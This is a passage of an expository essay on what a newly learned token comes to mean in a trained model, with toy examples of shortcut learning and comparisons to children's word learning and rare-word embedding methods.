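# What a newly learned token comes to mean inside a trained model

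## How a new token is added to a trained model, and why its meaning is uncertain

A learned token is a new word added to the vocabulary of a language or image model after the model has been trained. Its makers collect examples of what they want the word to stand for instead of writing a definition. They give the word a vector of numbers and run a training algorithm that adjusts the vector until the model behaves as the examples show, usually leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) mentions two typical uses, calling software tools in ToolkenGPT and representing visual concepts in Yo'LLaVA.

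The method takes little compute, but it leaves the word's meaning uncertain. A set of examples usually fits several meanings, and the algorithm arrives at one of them, or a mixture, for reasons that may have little to do with what the word's makers intended. This becomes a serious problem if a developer uses such a word in an AI system's objective, because the system's target is then whatever the vector actually represents.

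### Tokens, embeddings and activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which the model handles as a single item. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is split into several. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 splits "Frodo" into "F", "ro" and "do" (Hewitt, 2021, *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*).

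Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The embeddings form the rows of one table. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and each row holds 1,152 numbers in the smallest model and 5,376 in the largest, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). The smallest model's table therefore contains about 302 million numbers, and a new token adds only 1,152.

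After looking up the rows, the model passes them through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Its layers recompute the vector at each position using vectors at other positions. These intermediate vectors, called activations, depend on the surrounding text, while a token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs.

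*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) traces how a model processes the name "Layla", which enters as three pieces, "L", "ay" and "la". The first layer joins the first two pieces into "Lay", and the whole name comes together only in the fifth layer, at the position of the last piece. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) argue in *Token Distillation* that the layers construct the meaning of a word split into several pieces, so most of that meaning is absent from the input embeddings. A learned token has only one embedding row, but its meaning also depends on what the layers do with that row.

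Most learned tokens are added to frozen models, whose existing weights (the numbers set by earlier training) stay fixed while engineers train the new token. If engineers train the weights too, part of the token's meaning may lie in the changed weights as well as in its vector.

### Learning a token, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a token, *w*, for replies that are candid about how uncertain their claims are. The developer first adds *w* to the tokenizer's vocabulary and a row for it to the embedding table.

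The row then needs starting values, which can be random numbers or the average of all existing rows. If the new token replaces a word that the tokenizer used to split into pieces, the developer can instead use the average of the pieces' rows. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses this last method and describes the average as "a sensible starting point" that need not match the model's internal representation of the word. The developer can also copy the row of an existing word, called the starting word, so that *w* begins as its exact synonym.

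Next the developer puts *w* into example inputs and pairs each input with the output the model should give. One input might ask "Is the following reply *w*?", followed by a candid reply, with "yes" as the right output. Another might instruct the model to write a *w* reply, with a candid reply as the right output. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) use the term "insertion function" for the rule that places the token in the text. The token is trained only in the kinds of sentence this rule produces.

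Last comes the training itself. The model processes an input, and a loss function measures how far its output falls short of the desired one. The algorithm then works out how a small change to each number in the new row would alter the loss, moves the row a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In general form, the learned embedding is

$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x_i;v),\,y_i\big)$$

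where $v$ is the new row, $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights, $x_i$ is an input that contains the new token, $y_i$ is the desired output, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For text the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. Some researchers supply a preferred and a rejected output for each input and use a loss that favours the first over the second. In every version the minimisation runs over $v$ alone. The frozen weights still have a large influence, because the algorithm computes each adjustment by working backwards through them: they determine which changes to the row have any effect on the output.

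Freezing the weights brings a useful guarantee. As Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out, a user who leaves the new word out of a prompt gets exactly the original model. Strictly, this requires that the model can read the new token but cannot produce it, which is the arrangement that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, chose. If the model can also produce the token, the token competes with all the old ones for probability. Hewitt's 2021 article gives the size of the effect: the probability of every old token shrinks by the factor

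$$\frac{1}{1+e^{a}/Z}$$

where $a$ is the new token's score as the next word and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the old tokens. A row of zeros has $a=0$, so $e^{a}=1$, and in a model where $Z$ happens to be tiny the untrained newcomer takes nearly all the probability. Starting from the average of the existing output rows keeps $e^{a}$ at or below $Z/n$ for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, which makes the disturbance negligible. PyTorch's *resize_token_embeddings*, a standard software tool for the job, now starts from the average by default.

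A soft prompt is trained in almost the same way as a new token but has a different place in the input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the method as a way to adapt a frozen model to a task by training only a few vectors placed in front of the embedded text. For their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, a five-vector prompt has 20,480. The vectors don't correspond to any vocabulary item, so no one can type them, and they precede every input for the task. A learned token, by contrast, can go anywhere in a sentence, and a user can negate it, combine it with other words or ask about it. It will therefore turn up in many sentences unlike its training examples, where a mistaken meaning would show.

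### Why the examples leave the meaning open

Nothing in the formula refers to candour. The developer conveys that intention only through the choice of examples. As Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write, the word's meaning becomes "whatever makes the chosen preference loss lower". If two meanings lower the loss equally, the examples give no reason to prefer either. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a related puzzle about what an unfamiliar word refers to.

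Suppose all the candid replies in the developer's collection are also short. Brevity is then a shortcut feature, one that matches the intended concept in all the examples but not always elsewhere. The term is widely used in machine learning, although *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that it still has no single formal definition. The usual reference is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), whose best-known example is a classifier for pictures of cows. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a rule that detects grass will do well on those pictures but fail on a picture of a cow on a beach.

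They also describe a simpler case, in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners and are smaller. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by location or by counting white pixels. Testing on new pictures from the same source cannot show which rule it learned, because the same regularities hold there. Only pictures that break those regularities can. Similarly, a high score on held-out examples of the same kind is no evidence that the token *w* means candour and not brevity.

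### A worked example with two numbers

A two-number embedding is enough to show how this happens. Let the embedding of *w* be (*c*, *h*), where *c* represents candour, the intended concept, and *h* represents brevity, the shortcut feature. When asked whether a reply is *w*, the model computes a score, adding *c* if the reply is candid and *h* if it is short. It then answers yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, so a score of 0 gives an even chance.

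Every training reply is both candid and short, so the score in training is always *c* + *h* and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-(c+h)})$. Three quite different embeddings reach a score of 2:

| Embedding (*c*, *h*) | Training loss | Yes to a candid, long reply | Yes to a short reply without candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.127 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

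The first embedding means candour, the second means brevity and the third is a blend of the two. They are indistinguishable on the training data. More examples of the same kind would not separate them, and neither would the most obvious counterexamples, which are long, overconfident replies with "no" as the right answer. Such a reply has neither feature, so its score is 0 whatever *c* and *h* are, and it adds the same loss to all three rows. The developer would need replies with only one of the two features.

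The loss is the same for all three, so something else must determine which one training reaches. The first candidate is the frozen model. Suppose it is twice as sensitive to brevity as to candour, so that the training score is *c* + 2*h*. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the loss, so every step adds twice as much to *h* as to *c*. Starting from (0, 0), the embedding moves through (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) and reaches a score of 2 at (0.4, 0.8). At that point, the probability of a yes is 0.60 for a candid, long reply and 0.83 for a short reply without candour.

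Of the 2 points of score, candour accounts for 0.4 and brevity for 1.6. A twofold difference in sensitivity has become a fourfold difference in contribution because sensitivity affects both how fast *h* grows and how much each unit of *h* adds to the score.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. In the toy example, candour and brevity are equally predictive, but brevity is more available. A developer can inspect predictivity by going through the examples, but availability is a property of the frozen model that the developer may not know.

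The starting word matters as well. Suppose that one existing word already carries some candour, with the embedding (1, 0), and that another carries its opposite, with (−1, 0). Training from each of them to the same score of 2, with the same examples and the same model, gives:

| Start | End | Yes to a candid, long reply | Yes to a short reply without candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
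| (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.40 | 0.92 |

In the last row, training has again succeeded in reducing the loss to 0.127, but candour on its own now makes a yes less likely than chance. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, for linear models whose loss has an attainable minimum, if gradient descent reaches a perfect solution, it reaches the one closest to its starting point. Here, the embeddings with a score of 2 lie on a straight line, and each end point in the table is the point on that line nearest to the start.

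The toy example's loss never quite reaches zero, so the score of 2 is only a convenient place to stop. With further training, the embedding norm (the vector's length) would keep growing and the influence of the starting point would fade. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) finds that, for losses of this type in linear models, the final direction does not depend on the starting point at all. In the example, that direction is always one part *c* to two parts *h*, so endless training would remove the influence of the starting word but keep the bias towards brevity. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and often uses algorithms other than plain gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with some of these algorithms, the end point depends on the step size and on momentum (the carrying-over of earlier steps into later ones). A real model's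 output is also not a simple sum over the numbers in the embedding, so none of these results transfers exactly.

If a third number in the embedding has no effect on the score for any training example, its gradient is zero, so it keeps its value from the starting word. More generally, Gunasekar and colleagues show that training a linear model moves the vector only within the directions that the data span. With a few hundred examples, training would leave most directions in an embedding of 1,152 numbers unchanged. A learned token may thus keep much of its starting word, unnoticed until the token appears in a sentence where those directions matter.

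### Four senses of "meaning"

So far "meaning" has stood for which replies the model accepts as *w*. That is one of four things the word can refer to.

The first is behaviour, or what the token makes the model do. A prompt that calls for a *w* reply might produce a candid reply, a short one, or something else. The second is recognition, or which presented cases the model accepts as instances of *w*. The third is self-description, or what the model says when asked what *w* means, known in the literature as self-verbalization. The fourth is internal activity, or which activations the token produces and whether they resemble those of a familiar word such as "candid" or "brief".

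We expect these four to go together roughly in an ordinary speaker. Someone who can give a candid answer can generally recognise one and say what candour is. There is less reason to expect this of a learned token, because the training examples may exercise only one of the four. If *w* has appeared only in questions about finished replies, its effect in an instruction to write one is a by-product of that training. So is the model's description of the token, unless the training data include definitions, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues warn that such descriptions "may be unrelated or hallucinated". A description can also be correct for a poor reason. A token that began as a copy of "honest" might yield a fair description of candour from what remains of the starting word, whatever the token does to the model's replies. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues start from words unrelated to the concept,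 which makes a correct description harder to dismiss in this way.

Two tokens can differ in their activations but not in their behaviour, or the reverse. The embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2) act on the model through different features but give identical answers on every training example. Two other tokens may produce similar activations in an early layer but lead to different replies if later layers amplify the small difference between them.

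Which sense matters depends on how the token is used. In an instruction, *w* has to produce the right behaviour. If a developer uses *w* to decide which of a system's outputs earn a reward, the model has to recognise which outputs are *w*, including outputs unlike any in the examples, because training for reward will reinforce whatever the model classifies as *w*.

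## How children assign a meaning to a new word

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine posed a puzzle about unfamiliar words. A visitor who doesn't know the local language hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word may mean "rabbit", but *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics* (Smith and Yu, 2008) retells the story and lists other things the gesture takes in, including the grass, a tree, the rabbit's ears and the beauty of the whole scene. Quine himself suggested stranger meanings, such as an undetached part of a rabbit or a short stage in a rabbit's life. More pointing can never rule these out, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at both of them.

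In practice, ordinary alternative meanings cause more trouble than strange ones. A learner who takes "gavagai" to mean undetached rabbit parts will say it on the same occasions as everyone else, but one who takes it to mean grass will misuse it when there is a rabbit and no grass. Grass is a shortcut feature here, much as it was for the cow classifier.

Children somehow overcome such mistakes. *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (Medina, Snedeker and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that the average six-year-old knows 6,000 to 8,000 words, and adults teach few of these systematically. But experiments suggest that a child learns much less than a word's full meaning from the first encounter.

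### One exposure to "chromium"

*Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978) introduced a made-up name for olive green to 19 nursery-school children aged between three years and three years ten months. During an ordinary classroom activity, a teacher took each child aside, mentioned two trays and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Nobody told the child that this was a lesson. The child could fetch the right tray without attending to the new word, because "not the red one" was enough to identify it.

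Seven to ten days later, a research assistant tested what the child remembered. About ten weeks after the first exposure, the teacher used the word twice more, and the assistant repeated the tests seven to ten days after that. In one test, the assistant asked whether various words were colours, including the nonsense word "tearval" to catch children who say yes to everything. In another, the child had to find the chromium one among nine colours, and in a third, the child had to name the colour olive.

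| What the child did | After one exposure | After two more | Comparison children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged "chromium" a colour and "tearval" not | 4 of the 8 who understood the task | 6 of the 12 who understood it | none tested |
| Picked olive as the chromium one | 8 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 6 of 20 |
| Called olive something like "chromium", or said "I forgot" or "that's a hard one" | 2 of 19 | 5 of 19 | none |

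The comparison children in the second row had never heard the word "chromium", but six of them picked olive, compared with about two expected from random choice among nine colours. The 8 correct choices out of 19 are therefore weak evidence that a single exposure taught any child which colour the word named, and the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. There is somewhat better evidence that some children learned it was a colour word, though it rests on four children.

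Carey and Bartlett had reason to predict that every child would learn first that "chromium" was a colour word and only later which colour, but the data did not support that order. A few children knew only that it was a colour word. Three others showed the opposite pattern, choosing olive for "chromium" while denying that it was a colour, although they may have been guessing. Eight of the 19 learned nothing that the tests could detect, and only one had the whole meaning by the end. Two settled on a wrong meaning. When the assistant asked one of these two whether chromium was a colour, she answered, "I know, green." The other had passed every test a week after the first exposure, even calling olive "crum", but ten weeks later treated the word as a synonym of "green".

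Carey and Bartlett call the first, partial link between a word and a meaning "fast mapping". They distinguish it from completing the meaning, which is much slower and which most of the children had not finished after several months. *Word learning in children* (1987) extended the method to words for shapes and textures and found that even two-year-olds could quickly narrow down what such a word meant, most easily for shape words.

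### Choosing correctly and remembering little

In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) tested whether children could pick the right object for a new name, and then separately tested whether they remembered the name. They asked two-year-olds to find the object that went with each of eight new names among familiar and unfamiliar objects. The children were excellent at this, but five minutes later they were very poor at finding the same objects by name. They did retain the first four names of the session when an adult also drew attention to each object while saying its name.

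Other studies have found better retention. *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011) cites an experiment by Markson and Bloom (1997) in which children retained a single new word for a month. The number of words taught may explain some of the difference. Horst and Samuelson suggest that the many new pairings in one session compete with each other, and a child who hears only one new word has no such competition.

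An experiment by Markman and Wachtel (1988) helps explain how a child can choose correctly and learn almost nothing. They showed three-year-olds a familiar object, such as a cup, and one the children had no name for, such as a pair of tongs, and asked for "a dax". The children chose the unnamed object about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Markman and Wachtel proposed that children start by assuming that each object has only one name, which they called mutual exclusivity. A child who knows "cup" can then find the dax by elimination, without storing anything about the word.

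Carey and Bartlett had already run into this problem in their pilot study, where olive was the only colour on display that the children had no name for, so the children could pick it by elimination. For the main study they added maroon, a second colour the children had no name for. The comparison group still chose olive six times, which suggests that the change only partly solved the problem.

Experience seems to affect how strongly children assume that an object has only one name. According to *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025), bilingual children generally show this assumption less strongly than monolingual children, though the findings are not all consistent. This would be reasonable, since bilingual children know many objects by two names.

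### Which other things the word covers

A child can work out by elimination that "dax" refers to the tongs, but not whether it covers all tongs, all kitchen tools or everything made of shiny metal. To study how children extend a new word, Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed them a wooden object, called it a dax and then asked whether each of seven other objects was a dax. According to Scientific American, some had the same shape as the original but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched it in size and texture but not in shape. Children most often accepted the objects with the original shape, even when the size or texture differed, according to the summary in a Macmillan textbook.

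This preference, called the shape bias, helps a child learn "cup" but misleads them about "wood", which names a material. The bias may come from learning names. Most object names a young English speaker hears refer to things of similar shape, so each new noun would give the child another reason to attend to shape. Shape would then be the more available feature, in the sense used in the previous section, and a child would tend to generalize by shape even when the examples supported material equally well.

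The choice of examples carries information too. Someone who shows you three Dalmatians and calls each a "fep" probably doesn't mean "dog", because three dogs picked at random would rarely all be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) turned this reasoning into a model of word learning. For a candidate meaning $h$ that covers all $n$ examples in the set $X$, the model gives

$$P(h\mid X)\;\propto\;P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

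where $P(h)$ is how plausible the meaning was beforehand and $|h|$ is the number of things it covers. A meaning that leaves out any of the examples gets probability zero. The factor $1/|h|$ is the chance of drawing a particular example from everything the word covers. Smaller meanings therefore gain with each example that fits them, a result known as the size principle.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 dogs are Dalmatians, and that a learner initially gives a new word a 0.95 probability of meaning "dog" and a 0.05 probability of meaning "Dalmatian". After the learner hears the word used for one Dalmatian, "Dalmatian" has a weight of 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005 and "dog" has a weight of 0.95 × 1/100 = 0.0095. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.34 for "Dalmatian" and 0.66 for "dog". Each further Dalmatian multiplies the odds in favour of "Dalmatian" by ten.

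| Examples of the word | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One Dalmatian | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Two Dalmatians and a poodle | 0 | 1 |

In experiments, learners also tend to extend a word to the everyday category ("dog") after one example, and they extend it more narrowly after several similar ones. It is less certain that they do anything like this calculation. Perfors (2014) presents Bayesian models as accounts of what a learner should infer. When people behave differently, researchers can revise the models, for instance by adding memory limits, which makes the models useful but also hard to refute. *Word learning as category formation* (2025) gets the same narrowing without any probabilities. In its model, a learner who sees several examples together compares them directly, and the features that recur (spots, say) become more likely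 to enter the stored meaning. Seeing the examples side by side therefore matters in this model but not in the formula, which has no term for timing.

The formula also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the things the word refers to. If the speaker lives next to a Dalmatian breeder, three Dalmatians in a row are likely even if "fep" means "dog", and a learner who applies the size principle will make the meaning too narrow. The same problem can arise when a developer collects all the examples for a learned token from one convenient source.

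### One guess at a time, or many

*The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* argues that children evidently don't face the problem of Quine's visitor, who hears "gavagai" once, because they hear a word in many situations and can use what stays constant. A child who hears "ball" and "bat" while looking at a ball and a bat can't tell which word goes with which object. If the child later hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog, the child can match "ball" to the ball, the only object present both times, and therefore "bat" to the bat.

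Smith and Yu tested whether infants can learn which word goes with which shape by tracking which ones occur together. They showed 28 twelve-month-olds and 27 fourteen-month-olds 30 training slides in less than four minutes. With each slide, the infants saw two unfamiliar shapes and heard two invented words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which shape. Across the slides, however, each of the six words always came with its own shape. At test, the infants saw two shapes and heard one word, and 46 of the 55 looked longer on average at the correct shape. In each age group, the preference was reliable for four of the six words.

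Most psychologists took results like these to mean that learners keep a running record of the objects present with each word. Medina and colleagues doubted that learners could keep such a record outside the laboratory. They played adults 40-second videos of parents talking to infants, with the sound off and a beep wherever the parent had said a certain word. In 7% of the videos, at least half the viewers guessed the word correctly, and none of those words was a verb. In 90%, fewer than a third did.

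In a second experiment, Medina and colleagues replaced the beeps with invented words and showed viewers five videos for each word. When the one informative video came first, 66% of guesses were right immediately after it, and 41% were still right after the fifth video. When the informative video came third or fifth, viewers' final guesses were significantly less accurate, although they had seen the same evidence. Viewers who saw only uninformative videos did not improve. A learner who tallied every possible referent should be about as accurate at the end whatever the order of the videos.

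Their alternative is that a learner makes one guess, remembers only that guess and drops it if the next situation doesn't fit. *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) tested this with simpler materials. Fifteen students heard 12 invented words five times each, each time with five pictures on the screen, and clicked on the picture they thought the word referred to. Accuracy rose over the five rounds, but the gradual improvement disappeared when Trueswell and colleagues sorted the answers by whether the student had clicked on the right picture for that word the time before. Students who had been right did better than chance on the next round. Students who had been wrong picked the correct picture one time in five, which is the chance rate, even though it had been on the screen both times. Neither their clicks nor their eye movements showed any memory of it.

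The criticism of the earlier work is sound, because either procedure could produce a final score above chance. Smith and Yu had already conceded that their results could not distinguish the two. But the case for single guesses also has weaknesses. Its evidence comes mostly from adults, while the gradual account is meant mainly for infants. Smith and Yu suggest that early associations may prepare the way for faster, more hypothesis-like learning later. Trueswell and colleagues acknowledge that someone watching a video may not notice what the child in it notices. Asking people to click on one picture in every round may also push them to commit to a single guess.

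Later work has moved towards combining the two procedures. *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent* (2021), in which people learned words while doing a second task, treats them as contributing together. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) examines what infants attend to in scenes recorded from a child's own viewpoint. An infant can link a word to the right object at once when that object is large and central. If something else is more salient, the infant may link the word to that instead, and then needs later situations to correct the mistake. A review, *What have we learned from 15 years of research on cross-situational word learning?* (2023), still describes both accounts as influential. In *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, Smith, Suanda and Yu favour the statistical account but also point out gaps in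 the evidence for it.

Gradient descent is closer to the gradual account, since every example moves the same vector a little. But a bad start can also do lasting damage in gradient descent, as in the toy example with two starting words.

### What a correct first choice leaves untested

Developmental researchers have had to add several checks to the question "which one is the dax?". Carey and Bartlett's "tearval", their extra unnamed colour and their untaught comparison group all test whether the child would have given the same answer without knowing the word. The control task is easy to run and can change the conclusion, as it did for the 8 children out of 19.

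Testing children after a delay separately checks whether they remember a new word. *Remembering New Words* points out that much of the research inspired by Carey and Bartlett tests children immediately, so it measures their ability to infer what the word refers to more than their memory of the word.

*The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning* reports that ten-month-olds could link two new words to two objects after a brief session, but did not extend the words to other objects of the same kind. A test that used only the original objects would have missed this failure. Training the infants on several examples of each kind did not help. There was weak evidence of extension only when the two words were paired with very different kinds of object and the infants had plenty of time to respond.

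Extension and contrast matter most for a learned token. The useful items are contrast pairs, two things that are alike except that only one shows the intended concept. Landau, Smith and Jones similarly changed the shape, size or material of their test objects while keeping other properties fixed.

### The same tests on vision-language models

Researchers have begun to run versions of these experiments on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) made pictures of 90 things, some familiar, some composites (such as a boar combined with a toaster) and some entirely new. They gave each thing an invented name and altered its picture step by step, up to 20 times in a single respect, for example by removing parts or shifting the colour. Five models then judged whether the altered thing could still have the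 name. Thirty people gave 2,400 judgements on a subset of the same cases, using a scale from 1 (full disagreement) to 7 (full agreement).

The models showed something like a shape bias. Changes in size or colour mostly left their ratings near 7, while removing many parts lowered them to between 1 and 2. People ranked the kinds of change in the same order but were much stricter. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Some of this leniency may be unrelated to the concept, since Tür and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL rated 30% of pairs of completely unrelated objects at 6. None of the five models is among the strongest of 2026, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

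In another task, the models had to supply the name themselves. They used the invented name least often for familiar objects, such as a chair that the prompt had called a "blomwich", and most often for entirely new ones. Tür and colleagues compare this with mutual exclusivity, but the models could do this without assuming that things have only one name. A model trained on many chairs captioned "chair" will assign that word a high probability whatever name the prompt has just introduced.

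Direct tests of mutual exclusivity have given varied results. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* describes findings for models trained on pictures and written words as mixed, but says that a model trained on pictures and spoken words reliably reproduced the bias of monolingual children. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) found no such bias in small models trained only on the text of speech to children. These models tended to track repeated words instead, perhaps because without pictures they had no objects to name. *MEBench* (2025) offers a benchmark for the bias in vision-language models, using invented labels such as "dax" and "toma".

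These comparisons are only a partial guide to learned tokens. In Tür and colleagues' experiments, each invented name consisted of three existing tokens and was introduced in the prompt. No embedding changed, and the name had a meaning only while the example was in the prompt. A learned token's row stays in the embedding table after training, so the forgetting that Horst and Samuelson found has no real counterpart, but the model no longer has access to the examples.

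Mutual exclusivity has no counterpart in the basic training loss either, since nothing there discourages a new token from duplicating an old one.

Whether the size principle applies depends on the form of the training. Take the 100 dogs again, and suppose that a developer trains a token only on questions of the form "Is this a *w*?", always about a Dalmatian and always answered "yes". The model can answer perfectly whether the token means "dog" or "Dalmatian", so the loss is the same for both meanings however many Dalmatians the developer adds. Now suppose that the model must produce an example of *w*, and the right output is always a Dalmatian. If the token makes the model spread its probability evenly over all the dogs, each gets 1/100, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the model spreads it evenly over only the Dalmatians, each gets 1/10, for a loss of about 2.3. Training then favors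 the narrow meaning from the first example, because the loss includes no prior preference for "dog".

People also start with a set of likely meanings. In Trueswell and colleagues' first two experiments, more than 97% of the meanings that participants gave at the end were everyday categories such as "cat" or "door", rather than broader or narrower ones such as "animal" or "Manx". Gradient descent has no such set and can stop at any vector that lowers the loss, including a blend of two features that a child would be unlikely to try.

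## Learning rare and invented words from a few sentences

Researchers working on text faced a version of the child's problem well before large language models existed. Some words occur in only a few sentences, and those sentences are the only evidence for what the words' vectors should be.

In the 2010s, word vectors usually came from programs such as word2vec, which trains one vector per word to predict the words that occur near it. No further layers process the vectors, so a word's meaning in such a system is just its vector's position relative to the others. Researchers compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

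Word2vec needs many occurrences of a word to learn its meaning. In *High-risk learning*, Herbelot and Baroni (2017) removed the learned vectors for 300 words and trained word2vec on a one-sentence Wikipedia definition of each. For each word, they ranked the whole vocabulary of 259,376 words by closeness to the new vector. The word's original vector, learned from all of Wikipedia, had a median rank of 111,012, only slightly better than random placement.

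### Adding up the surrounding words

The simplest remedy is to skip the training and average the vectors of the words around the new one:

$$u=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{w\in c}v_w$$

Here $C$ is the set of contexts in which the new word occurs, $|c|$ is the number of words in context $c$, and $v_w$ is the vector of word $w$.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested this idea in 2017 on "chimeras", invented concepts that blend two related things. The valtuor, for example, is a cross between a cucumber and celery. The system is given two to six real sentences about cucumbers or celery, with the invented word in place of the real one, and rates how similar a valtuor is to various other things. About 143 people rated each chimera in the same way. They rated the valtuor's similarity to rhubarb at 3, to onion at 2.86 and to limousine at 1.29. They also rated it as more like a cushion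 (1.71) than a pear (1.43), so the human ratings are a rough standard. The system's score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one, which is 1 if the two orders are identical.

Herbelot and Baroni's method, Nonce2Vec, initializes the new word's vector as the sum of the surrounding words' vectors, then trains it with a modified word2vec. The training steps start 40 times larger than usual and shrink exponentially, and the method uses 15 words of context on either side instead of 5. It updates only the new word's vector, because such large steps would otherwise pull the familiar words' vectors towards the new one.

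This helped with definitions but not with chimeras. Herbelot and Baroni suggest that the method makes its largest updates on the first sentence, and a randomly chosen first sentence may contain little information about the word. The adults in Medina and colleagues' video experiment also did best when the informative example came first.

In *A La Carte Embedding*, Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) found another weakness in plain averaging. Nearly all word vectors share a few directions, and adding many vectors strengthens this shared part relative to what distinguishes one context from another. Deleting words like "the" and "of" helps, but content words like "kitchen" and "engine" also have some of the shared part.

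Their solution is to learn a correction from words that already have good vectors. For each such word they compute the context average $u_w$ and find the matrix $A$ that best turns these averages into the true vectors:

$$A=\arg\min_{A}\sum_{w}\alpha_w\,\lVert v_w-Au_w\rVert^2,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=A\,u_{\text{new}}$$

The weights $\alpha_w$ make frequent words count more, since their vectors are more reliable. Once $A$ is known, computing a new word's vector takes only one multiplication by $A$.

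Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is for the part common to all words, and the second runs from machinery (negative) to food (positive). "Cucumber" has the vector (1, 2) and a context average of (4, 1), while "engine" has the vector (1, −2) and a context average of (4, −1). The only matrix that maps both context averages to the correct word vectors divides the first number by 4 and doubles the second. A new word has a context average of (4, 0.5). Its cosine with "cucumber" is 0.55 and with "engine" 0.33, so it looks mildly similar to both. The matrix turns (4, 0.5) into (1, 1), and the cosines become 0.95 and −0.32.

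Khodak and colleagues compared all these methods on both tests:

| Method | Median rank of the right vector, from a definition | Chimeras, 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 111,012 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Averaging, all words | 3,381 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Averaging without function words | 861 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Nonce2Vec | 623 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
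| À la carte | 165.5 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A median rank of 165.5 puts the right vector among the nearest 0.1% of the vocabulary, which is impressive for a single sentence. But for half the words, 165 or more other words were closer to the new vector than the right one was. We'd expect roughly this from a method that finds a word's topic but not its sense. The arithmetic also suggests this limit, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. "A tax on imports, not exports" and "a tax on exports, not imports" have exactly the same average, so multiplying by $A$ gives the same vector for both.

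The chimera test also requires little more than knowing a word's topic. A model that knows only that a valtuor is something to eat can rank rhubarb above a limousine.

### Grammatical category without a sense

Transformers made it possible to train a new word's vector inside a model that handles whole sentences. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, did this with BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They trained the embeddings of two unused vocabulary items on one sentence each and froze the rest of the model. If we call the new words "blick" and "dax", the training sentences might be "A blick needs two people" and "She dax at the group". Each test sentence had a gap where only a noun or only a verb would fit, and BERT passed if it gave the right new word the higher probability.

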